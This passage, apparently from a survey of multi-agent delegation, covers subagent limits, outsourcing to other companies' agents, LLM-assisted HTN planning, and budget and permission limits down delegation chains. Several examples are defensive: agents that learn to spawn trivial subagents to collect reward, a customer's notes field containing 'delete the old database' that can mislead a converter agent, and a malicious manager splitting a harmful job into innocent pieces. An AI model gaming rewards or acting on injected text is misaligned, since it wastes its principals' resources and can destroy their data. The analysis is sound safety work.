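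Codex has a restricted version of this for simple batches. It starts one subagent for each row of a table, and each subagent must report exactly once. By default, a subagent has 30 minutes to finish. If it stops without reporting, Codex marks its row with an error. This is a simple answer to a question Smith left open, how a manager detects a failed contractor, but it can't catch a subagent that reports the wrong result.

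### How deep and how wide

SearchSwarm allows one level of subagents, because its subagents don't have the tool for starting others. Codex also allows one level by default, with up to six agents open at once. OpenAI advises users not to raise this limit on depth unless necessary, because with a higher limit a broad instruction to delegate can make each subagent start its own batch of subagents. The agents that Lumer and colleagues studied could nest three levels deep by default.

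OpenClaw, another agent program, allows five levels and up to five active subagents per agent. If every agent used its full allowance, there could be

$$5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3{,}125 = 3{,}905$$

subagents active at the same time. A further setting allows eight to run at once, but OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about what it covers. On one page the eight are a global limit, which would prevent almost all of this. On another page of the OpenClaw documentation, each agent that starts subagents has its own eight, which would prevent none of it. As in Codex CLI, agents at the depth limit have no tools for starting others.

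Few tasks seem to need this much depth. Gandhi and colleagues trained their agents on one set of tasks with a limit of six levels, then allowed twelve. On the hardest tasks, the agents used up to ten levels. But nearly every successful attempt to gather facts from a long transcript used only one, because dividing the transcript into chunks once was enough.

### Hiring an agent from another company

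When agents belong to different owners, a company can't start a copy of someone else's agent whenever it wants one, so it again has to find a contractor. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this situation in April 2025. As *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its network address and how a client must prove its identity. A client agent sends a task to a remote agent and can follow it through defined stages. The two can share context and negotiate whether to exchange text, audio or video.

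An Agent Card resembles the message an idle node sent in Smith's Contract Net to advertise its abilities, except that the card is always available. Agents using A2A negotiate the format of their exchange, but not the price or who should do the work, so the client needs another way to choose among several suitable cards. Bhatt and colleagues add that A2A alone doesn't solve the problem of verifying results or of agents working at cross purposes.

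They propose COALESCE, a method for deciding whether to outsource a subtask. The agent divides its task, looks for contractors with the right skills, and compares the cost of doing each subtask itself with the cost of outsourcing it. The outsourcing cost includes the contractor's price, the delay, the data transfer, integrating the result, and the risk of relying on another agent. This improves on Sandholm's prices, which covered only the bidder's own costs. A COALESCE client could count an unencrypted connection against a cheap contractor if it knew the connection was unencrypted.

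In 239 simulations, COALESCE reduced costs by an average of 41.8%. In a test with 240 real tasks, using GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it saved 20.3%. That result depended on epsilon-greedy exploration, in which an agent normally follows its decision rule but occasionally makes a random choice to see how well it works. Without the random choices, the saving fell to 1.9%. Bhatt and colleagues rightly regard this as a serious weakness, because the cost comparison alone produced hardly any of the savings. Random choice is also a poor way to select a company that will handle customer data, so the record-moving agent would do better to explore with made-up records.

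### Tests of agents that can start copies of themselves

Gandhi and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments on whether delegation improves results. They trained small language models on three kinds of task using reinforcement learning, or trial and error. One version of each model could start copies of itself, which could start further copies, while the other had to work alone.

In the crafting tasks, an agent had to make an item from ingredients that it might first have to make from other ingredients. In the transcript tasks, it had to gather information from long recordings of Dungeons & Dragons games. In the research tasks, it had to answer questions by following a chain of facts across the web. The table lists the single agent's result first, then the delegating agent's. Steps and times come only from tasks on which both agents had some success.

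| Task | Success rate or score | Steps | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 97% → 100% | 11 → 21 | 6.6 → 8.8 |
| Crafting, medium | 87% → 98% | 60 → 109 | 38 → 21 |
| Crafting, hard | 20% → 88% | 252 → 694 | 180 → 73 |
| Transcripts | 0.20 → 0.32 | 7 → 62 | 13 → 175 |
| Web research | 24% → 40% | 5 → 121 | 13 → 233 |

The delegating agent did better than the single agent everywhere, most of all on hard crafting tasks. Both had trained only on crafting tasks of medium difficulty. The ingredients of a hard item are often medium items, so the delegating agent could probably split an unfamiliar task into several that it had practised. The web research result is less certain because it rests on 50 questions, of which the single agent answered 12 and the delegating agent 20.

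### More room to read

Some of the gain came from the extra context windows. In another version of the crafting test, Gandhi and colleagues limited each window to 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. The single agent then completed 24% of all crafting tasks and the delegating agent 95%, a gap of 71 percentage points. In the test shown in the table, where every task fitted into one window, they completed 73% and 96%, a gap of 23 points. About two-thirds of the larger gap therefore depended on the single agent running out of space in its window.

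The transcript test has a related problem. The training service limited context windows to 32,000 tokens, and the shortest transcripts had about 55,000. The single agent couldn't read a whole transcript during training, so it learned to search for text patterns instead, which was quick but inaccurate. In the final test it had a window of 256,000 tokens, but it had already learned to work without reading everything. The delegating agent had learned to split the transcript and have copies of itself read the pieces. A single agent trained with a larger window might have done much better than 0.20.

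For the record move, this suggests delegating reading-heavy work, such as looking through error logs from two million conversions. Comparing totals in the two databases takes so little space that using a subagent would mostly add the work of writing a brief.

### Faster or slower

Delegation made hard crafting tasks 2.5 times faster and web research about 18 times slower. The difference depends mainly on whether subtasks can run at the same time. In crafting, 84% of subagents ran alongside others, compared with fewer than 2% in web research, where the answer to one question usually determines the next.

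In the record move, the twenty country exports can run in parallel, like the crafting tasks. The five main parts are more sequential, like the steps of a web search, so passing them along a chain of subagents would only add waiting time. Parallel work also has to be large enough to be worth dividing. On the easy crafting tasks, the single agent was slightly faster, much as Smith's formula predicts when handing over a task takes long compared with doing it.

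### More computation

The delegating agents also took more steps, from about twice as many on easy crafting tasks to 23 times as many in web research. An agent that works alone could also take extra steps, for instance by attempting each task several times. Agentless, one of the systems in Rombaut's study, similarly writes 20 or more candidate repairs for a bug and chooses among them by majority vote, without delegating.

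Gandhi and colleagues didn't compare the two versions with equal computation, but a rough calculation indicates how much it could matter. On hard crafting tasks, the delegating agent took 2.8 times as many steps. If the single agent, with its 20% success rate, made three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%.$$

This is far below 88%, and it is an overestimate, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. So delegation probably helped on these tasks in ways that more attempts would not have.

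For web research, a single agent with a 24% success rate would have a 42% chance of getting at least one correct answer in two independent attempts, slightly more than the delegating agent's 40%. The delegating agent's extra steps could therefore account for its whole gain, although the single agent would have to recognise which of its two answers was right. Counting steps may also exaggerate how much more computation the delegating agent used, because the model processes more text in a step late in a long conversation than in a step in a fresh context window.

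Training needs equal care about how much an agent delegates. In some runs, Gandhi and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for good delegation. With $s$ for its own success, $C$ for the subagents it started directly and $s_c$ for the success of subagent $c$, the reward was

$$R = s + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} s_c,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, for example 0.4. The fraction turns the bonus into a success rate. As an experiment, they rewarded the number of successful subagents instead. An agent that completed its task and started 20 trivial subtasks would earn 1.4 under the original rule and 9 under the altered one. The agents duly learned to start more and more subagents for easy, unnecessary work, and their success rate dropped after about 40 rounds of training. A company that pays contractors for each completed subtask could expect much the same.

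### Reading every entry

Lumer and colleagues tested their script-writing agents on 199 questions from OOLONG, the same family of tests that Ehrlich and Blackman used for Volt. With GPT-5, the agents scored 81.36%. In an earlier evaluation, a coding agent with the same model but no subagents scored 71.75%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the recursive agents scored 89.77%.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the ten-point difference to the software around the model, since the model was the same. That is reasonable, but the software differed in several ways. The coding agent wrote a script that searched for text patterns, while the recursive agents had a model read the entries. The recursive agents also processed more text, because many subagents reread the same document, and Lumer and colleagues didn't measure the cost. Separate model calls alone might have produced the gain, although an earlier system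 that used calls without tools scored only 64.38%.

The gain is also less consistent than they claim. They report improvements at every document length, up to four million tokens, but with GPT-5 the recursive agents scored below the coding agent's overall average of 71.75% at four of the 13 lengths: 57.1% at 262,000 tokens, 53.3% at one million, and 66.7% at both two and four million. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 15 questions at each length, and the coding agent may also have scored below its average on long documents. The recursive agents did best on documents that would fit in a single window, scoring 86% or more at every length up to 64,000 tokens.

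### Delegation as a skill

A model with a delegation tool won't necessarily use it well. Lan and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Without subagents, the model scored 47.7. When they added the tool and described only its inputs, the score rose to 50.0. With their full instructions on when to delegate, how to write a brief and how to report, the score reached 57.7. Most of the gain came from the instructions, but these also led the model to start more subagents, so some of the gain may reflect more computation.

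A smaller model, Tongyi DeepResearch, never used the delegation tool, even with the full instructions. After Lan and colleagues trained it on examples of successful delegation, its score on the full BrowseComp rose from 43.4 to 68.1. Another model of the same size reached 67.9 by managing its context in other ways, so delegation isn't the only way to reach such a score.

They then switched off delegation and gave the trained model a single window. It scored 52.0 on the 200 questions, compared with 43.5 for the untrained model under the same conditions. About a third of the improvement remained without subagents. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to break a question into parts and keep track of them, which is useful even to an agent that does every part itself.

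## Can a language model supply decompositions that a planner can check?

Nobody approves the decompositions that language-model agents write as they work, but a program can check some of them. The language model proposes subtasks, and a planner with formal descriptions of the actions checks whether each action's preconditions hold when it is due to run, whether the order works, and whether the result achieves the task's goal. This could help where an HTN planner has no suitable method, because a language model can nearly always suggest a decomposition.

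### ChatHTN step by step

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, describe a planner that works this way. Like SHOP, it always has exactly one next task. Unlike ordinary HTN planners, it requires the author to give every compound task preconditions and effects, and the effects define what the task should achieve. ChatHTN then proceeds as follows:

1. If the next task is primitive, ChatHTN applies it if its preconditions hold. Otherwise it backtracks.
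2. If the next task is compound, ChatHTN tries the applicable methods one after another. After each method's subtasks it adds a verifier task, an action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the compound task's effects.
3. If no method leads to a complete plan, ChatHTN asks ChatGPT for a sequence of primitive tasks, adds the same verifier task at the end, and continues.

Each query takes two prompts. The first is a request for ChatGPT to break down the task, and it includes the available actions, the task's preconditions and effects, and the current state. The second is an instruction to rewrite the answer using only the names of the available actions, one per line, so that the planner can process them like any other tasks.

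In this version of the earlier example, the damaged customer record, $r$, is the only record in its batch. An available action can repair it, but no method uses that action, so ChatHTN queries ChatGPT for a way to convert the batch. The task's stated effect is that the new copy contains every record in the batch's file.

| ChatGPT's answer | What the planner finds |
|---|---|
| Convert r | It can't apply the converter, because r is damaged |
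| Repair r | It can apply the repair, but the verifier task fails because r isn't in the new copy |
| Repair r, convert r | It can apply both actions, and the verifier task succeeds |

ChatHTN also adds verifier tasks after hand-written methods. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to find that carefully written methods could lead to wrong plans once ChatGPT supplied some of the other decompositions.

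### What the soundness claim covers

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe ChatHTN as provably sound, by which they mean that any plan it returns correctly achieves the tasks. Their formal definition is narrower than this may sound. Suppose ChatHTN starts in state $s_0$ with the compound tasks $t_1, \dots, t_n$. Any plan it returns consists of one stretch of actions for each task. Every action is executable, and if $s_i$ is the state after the stretch for $t_i$, then

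$$\mathit{eff}(t_i) \subseteq s_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A task's effects must therefore hold when that task ends, but not necessarily when the plan ends. If the company asks for "export the records" and then "free up disk space", ChatHTN may return a plan that exports the records and then deletes the export file. The definition also allows any side effects that don't stop a later action or verifier task.

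The guarantee also depends on actions doing what their descriptions say. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that structured plans can help agents that carry out tasks on websites, but that execution remains the main bottleneck.

For the record move, the most important limit is that ChatHTN can return a plan that doesn't come from the author's methods. Suppose the only method for "move the records" includes checking the new copy, but the checking tool is broken. An ordinary HTN planner would find no plan. ChatHTN would eventually ask ChatGPT for a way to do the whole task. If the task's stated effects are only that the applications use the new copy and the old copy is gone, "export, convert, switch over, delete" passes the verifier even though it omits the check. The company can prevent this by adding "new copy is checked" to the stated effects or, better, by making it a precondition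 of the switch-over.

When Muñoz-Avila and colleagues made a problem unsolvable but left every method in place, ChatHTN queried ChatGPT three or four times in each domain before giving up. ChatGPT proposed plans, but the verifier tasks rejected them.

ChatHTN isn't complete, so it may miss a plan that exists. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 Turbo on one problem in each of three domains: parcel delivery, a household robot, and search and rescue. They removed one method at a time, or all the methods for one task, and allowed up to five attempts. ChatHTN solved nearly every case, usually at the first attempt, though the top-level delivery task took up to five attempts. These tests demonstrate the checks, but one problem per domain is too few to estimate a success rate.

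### Turning answers into methods

ChatHTN doesn't keep ChatGPT's answers, so a hundred damaged records would require at least a hundred queries. Each takes several seconds, compared with a few hundred nanoseconds for applying a method. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, therefore turn each successful answer into a reusable method. Their program replaces names such as $r$ with variables, then works backwards through the actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ to find out what must be true at the start. It begins with the task's effects, $g_m$, and for each action calculates

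$$g_{i-1} = (g_i \setminus add(a_i)) \cup pre(a_i).$$

For "repair r, convert r", $g_2$ is "r is in the new copy". The converter needs a file and an undamaged record, so $g_1$ is "r has a file and is undamaged". The repair removes the damage and needs only the file, so $g_0$ is "r has a file". The learned method can then repair and convert any single record that has a file, without another query.

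Xu and Muñoz-Avila say that this procedure guarantees a learned method will work wherever its preconditions hold. But their formula doesn't account for which facts actions delete. Suppose the planner learns to relocate a file by copying it from $x$ to $y$ and then deleting it at $x$. If $x$ and $y$ are the same place in a later task, this method would destroy the file. The verifier task would catch the mistake during planning, so it is still needed after a learned method.

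They tested the program on ten random problems in each of two domains, removing one method at a time. With learning, the planner made fewer queries and solved at least as many problems, partly because each extra query could return a wrong answer. The planner did worst, with or without learning, when it had no main method for the top-level task. ChatGPT then had to write the whole plan, which could run to more than 70 actions.

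ChatGPT could answer only with primitive tasks, so the planner couldn't learn recursive methods. For example, from an answer that rescued two survivors at one location, the planner learned a method for rescuing exactly two. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) introduces ChatHTN+, a version that also accepts compound subtasks.

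They found that the language model sometimes proposed decompositions that were "locally valid but globally flawed". In the record move, the model might suggest saving space by deleting the original export file and both half-files after converting half $A$. The verifier task for half $A$ would succeed, and the planner would discover the problem only when it found no file for half $B$. It would then have to backtrack one step at a time, making more queries along the way. When ChatHTN+ started without methods and had a limit of 30 prompts, it failed on medium and large problems in two of four domains.

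*SAGE* (2026), a planner for household tasks, limits repairs to the sub-goal that failed. This saves work if the mistake is in that sub-goal, but here the failure appears in half $B$ and the mistake is in half $A$.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila had more success when ChatHTN+ learned from very small problems first. A language model solved these problems, a program checked the solutions and divided them into subtasks, and the planner learned methods for the subtasks, starting with the simplest. The methods also worked on much larger problems. In the two easier domains, though, this preparation used more tokens than it saved.

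### Hierarchical plans without a planner's help

In *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model produces hierarchical plans by itself. They gave Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B a set of 614 totally ordered problems, in 15 domains, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The model wrote 190 plans in a valid format, and 25 of them were correct, which is 4% of all problems. It wrote only 16 decompositions in a valid format, and none was correct. Eighteen of the correct plans were for Freecell, a card game that was also the weakest domain for the competition's winning planner.

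In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025), the same team later had a language model write the formal description of a problem and left the planning to a planner. They gave 2,270 problems described in ordinary English to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model translated each problem once into PDDL, the standard language for classical planning, and once into HDDL, which adds tasks and methods.

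| Stage reached | Classical | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| A program could extract all the parts | 757 (33%) | 903 (40%) |
| A planner could load the description | 461 (20%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| The planner found a plan | 401 (18%) | 17 (0.7%) |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hierarchical version. The English text described the actions but no hierarchy, so the model had to invent one. It also had only one attempt. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), a later paper on classical descriptions, reports experiments that included feedback from planning tools, in which at least one description for each domain tested got a perfect score.

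Newer models are far better at classical planning than older ones. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems in eight domains and checked every plan with a validator. In the revised version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, and the best of three classical planners solved 234 with a 30-minute limit per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. With all names replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. The language models needed far more computation than the planners, which ran on a single processor core.

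These results make the roadmap's 4% a poor guide to what current models can do. But they don't show that the models can plan hierarchically, because the problems included no methods for the models to follow.

### Leaving the methods alone

A language model can also speed up a planner without changing what the planner may do. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote heuristics, short programs that estimate how many actions a partial plan still needs. The planner uses these estimates to decide which partial plan to extend next. A bad heuristic can slow the search, but it can't add an action that the methods don't allow. A company that uses its methods to require a check before the switch-over would keep that safeguard, but could lose it with ChatHTN.

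With one language model and one search algorithm chosen for each domain in advance, the planner solved 143 of 180 totally ordered problems. It solved 132 with one standard heuristic and 130 with another. The figure of 143 is slightly high because it includes every problem that any of the chosen model's heuristics solved. PANDA, a stronger planner, solved up to 153.

The nine language models wrote 928 heuristics, of which 482 solved at least one problem. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced working heuristics in only one of the six domains where Meneguzzi and colleagues tried them. This is weak evidence about their ability to plan, because most of the programs that failed the initial check, across all nine models, had the wrong inputs in their set-up function.

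People can also write the methods and give them to a language-model agent as guidance. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) found in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* that hand-written HTNs could help models with 20 or 70 billion parameters outperform one with 120 billion. HTNs written by language models helped less. But language models may be useful for correcting an existing HTN. In *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, Lutalo and Bercher (2026) used a language model to insert missing actions into methods so that a given plan became valid. This solved nearly three times as many cases as the earlier approach.

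### How much of the theory still applies

The complexity results for HTNs assume a finite set of methods, fixed in advance, with formally defined tasks and actions. A language model's possible answers don't form such a set, because nobody can list them. ChatGPT also often gave Muñoz-Avila and colleagues different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. An HTN's complexity class therefore doesn't apply to a system that asks a language model for new methods.

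ChatHTN can accept any executable sequence of actions that achieves a task's stated effects, so an acceptable plan for "move the records" exists exactly when a classical planner could reach those effects. If the planning problem has no variables, deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if plan existence for the author's own methods is undecidable. As with task insertion, the methods no longer rule out any executable plan that achieves the effects. But ChatGPT may never propose such a plan, even if one exists.

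Checking a proposed plan remains easy because the planner can track which task each action came from. Decompositions can grow exponentially whether a person or a model writes them, and may soon contain too many compound tasks to query the model about each one. Subtasks can still interfere with each other, as the two halves of the records did.

Decompositions in ordinary language are harder to check because they lack formal conditions. A planner can't test "sort out the customers with odd dates" until someone translates it into preconditions and effects. If a language model does the translation, it may make mistakes. An agent with a shell can also run commands that nobody has described, so the planner can't calculate their effects.

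### A sound plan for the wrong task

Suppose the planner also has an action for removing a record from a file, which the company uses to delete test entries. When queried for a way to convert the damaged record, ChatGPT might return "remove r from its file". The stated effect requires every record in the file to be in the new copy. Removing r leaves the file empty, so the verifier task succeeds. The plan is sound, but a customer is missing from the new database, and the original record is lost when the old copy is later deleted.

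Puerta-Merino and colleagues point out that a planner can likewise find a plan for a description that doesn't match the intended task. Comparing the result with a reference plan can't reliably show whether the description is right, because a wrong description can produce the same plan and a right one can produce a different plan. In their system, the language model writes both the actions and the goal the plan has to meet. ChatHTN's users write each task's effects themselves, so they have a chance to specify correctly what a plan must achieve.

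The company could require every customer in the old copy to be in the new one. The verifier would then reject a repair that removed the damaged record, but it would still accept one that replaced a missing address with an invented one.

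## How can budget, authority and risk be limited down a delegation chain?

A planner can reject a plan that would lose customer records, but it can't stop an agent that has the database password from acting outside the plan. A contract-net award can't either. It specifies the contractor's task, but the protocol doesn't limit what the contractor may spend, which data it may access or which of its rights it may pass on to subcontractors.

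### Budgets that add up

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, cite a research system in which two agents kept sending each other requests for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, running up a bill of $47,000. Ye and Tan therefore add resource limits to the contract net. Each contract specifies a task's inputs, outputs and tools, its budget and time limit, and its success criteria and stopping conditions. The budget can set separate limits on resources such as money, tokens and web searches.

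When an agent subcontracts, the budgets it gives out may not add up to more than its own. If $R_i$ is the budget of subcontract $i$, then for each kind of resource

$$\sum_i R_i \le R_{parent}.$$

Suppose the company gives the record-moving agent €100. The agent keeps €15 for its own work and €15 as a reserve, gives C €30 for the conversion, and divides €40 among the contractors for the other four parts. C keeps €6 and gives €12 to each of the two agents that convert the halves. The whole tree can spend only €100, however far these agents subdivide their work. If the agent with half $A$ needs only €8, the other €4 returns to a pool for agents that need more.

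C's own spending must also count. Giving each converter €15 would satisfy the formula, but any work C did itself would then take the conversion over €30. Ye and Tan address this with a second rule, which requires the combined consumption of all agents to stay within the total budget.

A budget also prevents endless delegation. If each new agent spends at least ten cents reading its instructions, a budget of €100 covers at most a thousand agents, whether they form one long chain or a single wide layer.

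### What the budget measurements cover

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. For each topic, a coordinating agent divided up to 100,000 tokens among three workers, which gathered material, analysed it and wrote a report. Ye and Tan report zero violations, meaning that the workers' budgets never added up to more than the coordinator's. But one worker with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

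Both results are possible because the software can count a model call's tokens only after the call returns, so it can refuse the next call but can't interrupt the current one. If all three workers had exceeded their budgets by 40%, they could have used 140,000 tokens without a violation in Ye and Tan's sense. A stricter system could cap the length of each call and allow a call only if the remaining budget covers that maximum. The test also had only one level of delegation. The arithmetic holds at any depth, but the opportunities to exceed a budget grow with the number of agents running at once.

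In another test, one agent wrote solutions to 70 programming problems and a second agent tested them. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem. With no token limit and up to six rounds, it used 34,606. Few runs could have come near the 50,000 limit, so most of the 90% reduction probably came from having fewer rounds and from prompts that showed the agents their remaining budget. The pair solved 53% of the problems under the tighter limits and 60% under the looser ones. Ye and Tan note that this difference isn't statistically significant, but a test with only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

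The rule also fails if an agent can copy its budget. If C's budget is only a number in its instructions, C could write "you have €30" to both converters. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, a budget object that a program can't duplicate or use again after handing it over. Crashes cause a similar problem, because a silent contractor may still be spending. The manager can't safely give the remaining money to a replacement until it has made sure the first contractor can no longer spend it.

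### Permissions that only get narrower

A cheap action can still do great damage. Deleting two million customer records might cost less than a cent, so the company has to limit what each agent may do as well as what it may spend.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, include the rule of privilege attenuation. An agent that delegates a task may pass on only the rights that the task requires, and never more than it holds. If $P$ is an agent's set of rights, then

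$$P_{contractor} \subseteq P_{manager}$$

at every step. Unlike money, rights don't run out when agents share them. Twenty exporters can all have permission to read the old database, so the rule compares sets instead of adding amounts.

For the record move, the rights might look like this:

| Agent | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Old database | Creates the export file |
| Converter | Export file | Creates half-files, adds records to the new database |
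| Checker | Both databases | Nothing |
| Switcher | Application settings | Application settings |
| Deleter | Old database | Deletes the old database |

The converter gets read access to the exported records but no right to delete anything. If it starts a subagent for half $A$, the subagent can't have that right either. A small drawback is that the converter can't remove its own half-files, so another agent has to clean them up.

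Attenuation concentrates rights at the top of the chain. The record-moving agent must hold the right to delete the old database to pass that right on, even though it never deletes anything itself. The company can avoid this by giving the right directly to the deleter, and only after the check has succeeded. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such just-in-time permissions for high-stakes tasks. The timing also enforces part of the plan, because if no agent has the right to delete before the check succeeds, none can delete too early, regardless of its instructions.

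Current tools often don't allow such fine distinctions. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, gives an agent either full use of a tool or none. They suggest credentials that each agent in a chain can restrict further before passing them on. For example, one agent might limit access to a single folder, and the next might limit it to reading.

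*AWCP* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler mechanism for files, a protocol that lets a manager open a folder to a contractor for a limited time, with read-only or read-write access. The contractor can accept less access than the manager offered. The manager can also hold back the contractor's changes until someone approves them, except when both agents work on a live shared folder. The record-moving agent could open the folder with the export file to the converter for an hour. But *AWCP* leaves permissions for individual files to future work, so the folder should contain nothing else. When the hour is up, the converter loses access to the folder but may still have a copy of the customer data.

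An agent can sometimes pass a task to another agent that has the right to do it, instead of being given that right itself. In one of Nie and colleagues' demonstrations, a user needed an official stamp on a contract. The user's agent had no right to use the digital seal, so it sent the contract to a compliance agent that did. The compliance agent first rejected the request because an identity document was missing. Once the user supplied the document, the compliance agent stamped the contract on its own machine, which the seal never left.

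### The confused deputy

Suppose a customer has typed "delete the old database before converting" into the notes field of her record. The converter has to read this text to do its job, and a language model may mistake it for an instruction. If the converter has the right to delete, the customer has in effect acquired that right too. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem (Hardy, 1988), in which someone without authority gets a deputy who has it to use it for them.

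Attenuation protects the old database here because the converter has no right to delete it. It protects less when agents send each other requests. The converter might ask the deleter to remove "a leftover file" and, by mistake or because of the customer's note, give the location of the old database. The deleter could then delete the database using a right that didn't come from the converter, so no agent would have passed on more than it held. To prevent this, the deleter would have to act only on rights that arrive with the request. The converter's request would then fail because it couldn't include the right to delete the old database.

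### Checking who granted what

These limits work between companies only if the old provider knows which agent is connecting and what the company has allowed it to do. If the agent logs in with an employee's password, it looks like the employee and has all of the employee's rights.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to extend two existing web standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth already lets a traveller give a calendar application access to her bookings with an airline. For an agent, the process has four steps:

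1. An employee logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is.
2. She registers the agent there, and it gets an identity of its own.
3. She signs a delegation credential that refers to both identities and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The agent presents the credential to the old provider, which verifies it before granting access.

The old provider can then record which agent did what and for whom, and the company can withdraw one agent's permission without changing anybody's password. The credential can also state what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that can read only text. A patient portal grants the agent the doctor's full access, and the agent produces a diagnosis without the video assessment in the file. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have requested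 a human review.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. "Move the records carefully" limits a task, and ordinary software can't enforce it because it can't check whether an agent is being careful. "Read this database and change nothing" limits a resource, and a database can enforce it even if someone has tricked the agent. They therefore want to build on resource limits. A language model could translate an employee's plain-language wishes into formal rules, which she would review before they take effect. They leave open how reliable the translation is. If the employee writes "no payment details" and the model overlooks a table with an unhelpful name, she has to notice the omission herself. She could instead be asked to approve each risky action, but people who see many such requests start to approve them without reading them.

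A valid credential may also rest on outdated authority, for instance if the employee has since moved to another department. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks each action against the same company records that govern human staff. The protocol also reserves the necessary amount under the agent's limits before it issues a single-use credential. Two agents therefore can't both spend the last €100 of a shared limit, and a deletion credential can't authorise a second deletion.

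### Dividing a task until someone can check it

Tomašev and colleagues' framework also covers how a manager divides a task, chooses contractors and checks their work. It is a proposal supported by arguments but no experiments.

Its main rule for dividing work is contract-first decomposition, under which a manager may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If verification is too subjective, costly or complex, the manager divides the task further until each piece can be verified by an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof. For example, "make sure the conversion went well" is too vague to delegate, but a manager could delegate making sure that every customer number in the old database appears exactly once in the new one.

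This works well for the conversion but badly for the deletion. Before deleting the old copy, the company wants to know that it will never need it again. Nobody can verify this, so the manager replaces it with checks that a program can run: whether both copies have the same number of customers, every listed field matches, and the applications run on the new copy. Suppose all three checks pass and the deleter goes ahead. A year later, a court asks who changed a customer's address and when. The old database kept a history of such changes, but nobody had listed it as a field, so the checks didn't cover it.

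Each part had an exact check, so the manager followed the rule. The mistake was in the division. If $\Phi$ is what the company wants and $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ are the conditions that the checks test, the company also needs to know that

$$\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_n \Rightarrow \Phi.$$

Contract-first decomposition requires a check for each $\varphi_i$ but not for this implication, which nobody can prove without a precise statement of $\Phi$. HTN plan verification doesn't help, because it takes the methods as given, and here the method is in doubt. Requiring these checks may even make matters worse, since a manager can comply by dropping any part of the question that has no exact test.

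Elsewhere, Tomašev and colleagues say that hard-to-verify tasks need either highly trusted contractors or expensive supervision, and this advice suits the deletion better. A person who knows the business could decide whether to delete, using the three checks as evidence. The company could also keep an offline backup for a few years so that a mistaken deletion could be undone.

Tomašev and colleagues also recognise that a malicious manager can split a harmful job into pieces that each look innocent, so that the harm appears only when the manager combines the results. A contractor that checks only its own piece would find nothing to object to.

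### Signed reports and withdrawn rights

In a chain where A delegates to B and B to C, A usually has no contract with C and may not even know that C exists. Tomašev and colleagues make B responsible for checking C's work. B sends A its own result, its signed report on C's work, and C's signed statement. A then checks B's work and whether B has properly checked C's. The signatures prove who made each claim and that nobody has altered it, but not that the claim is true. If C's mistake harms A, A holds B liable, and B can in turn hold C liable.

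In a long chain, it may be unclear who should pay for harm or who could have prevented it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and request new authority from a human. In the record move, the obvious place for such a point is just before the deletion.

The framework also calls for automatic revocation. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, its active credentials should become invalid across the whole chain. This complements Smith's termination messages, which travel down from manager to contractor and can get stuck at a crashed node. With revocation, the old provider refuses the next request even if the termination message didn't reach every agent. But the old provider has to check the credential's current status on each request.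 If it checks only the expiry date, a revoked agent can continue until that date.

Revocation can also leave work unfinished. If the company revokes the converter's rights midway through half $B$, the new database contains about three-quarters of the customers, and another agent needs the rights to finish the job or clean up.

### Many small risks

Even with narrow permissions, some agents must be able to do things that nobody can undo. In the earlier tree of 84 delegated tasks, suppose each task has its own agent, every agent can act irreversibly, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is

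$$1 - 0.999^{84} \approx 8\%.$$

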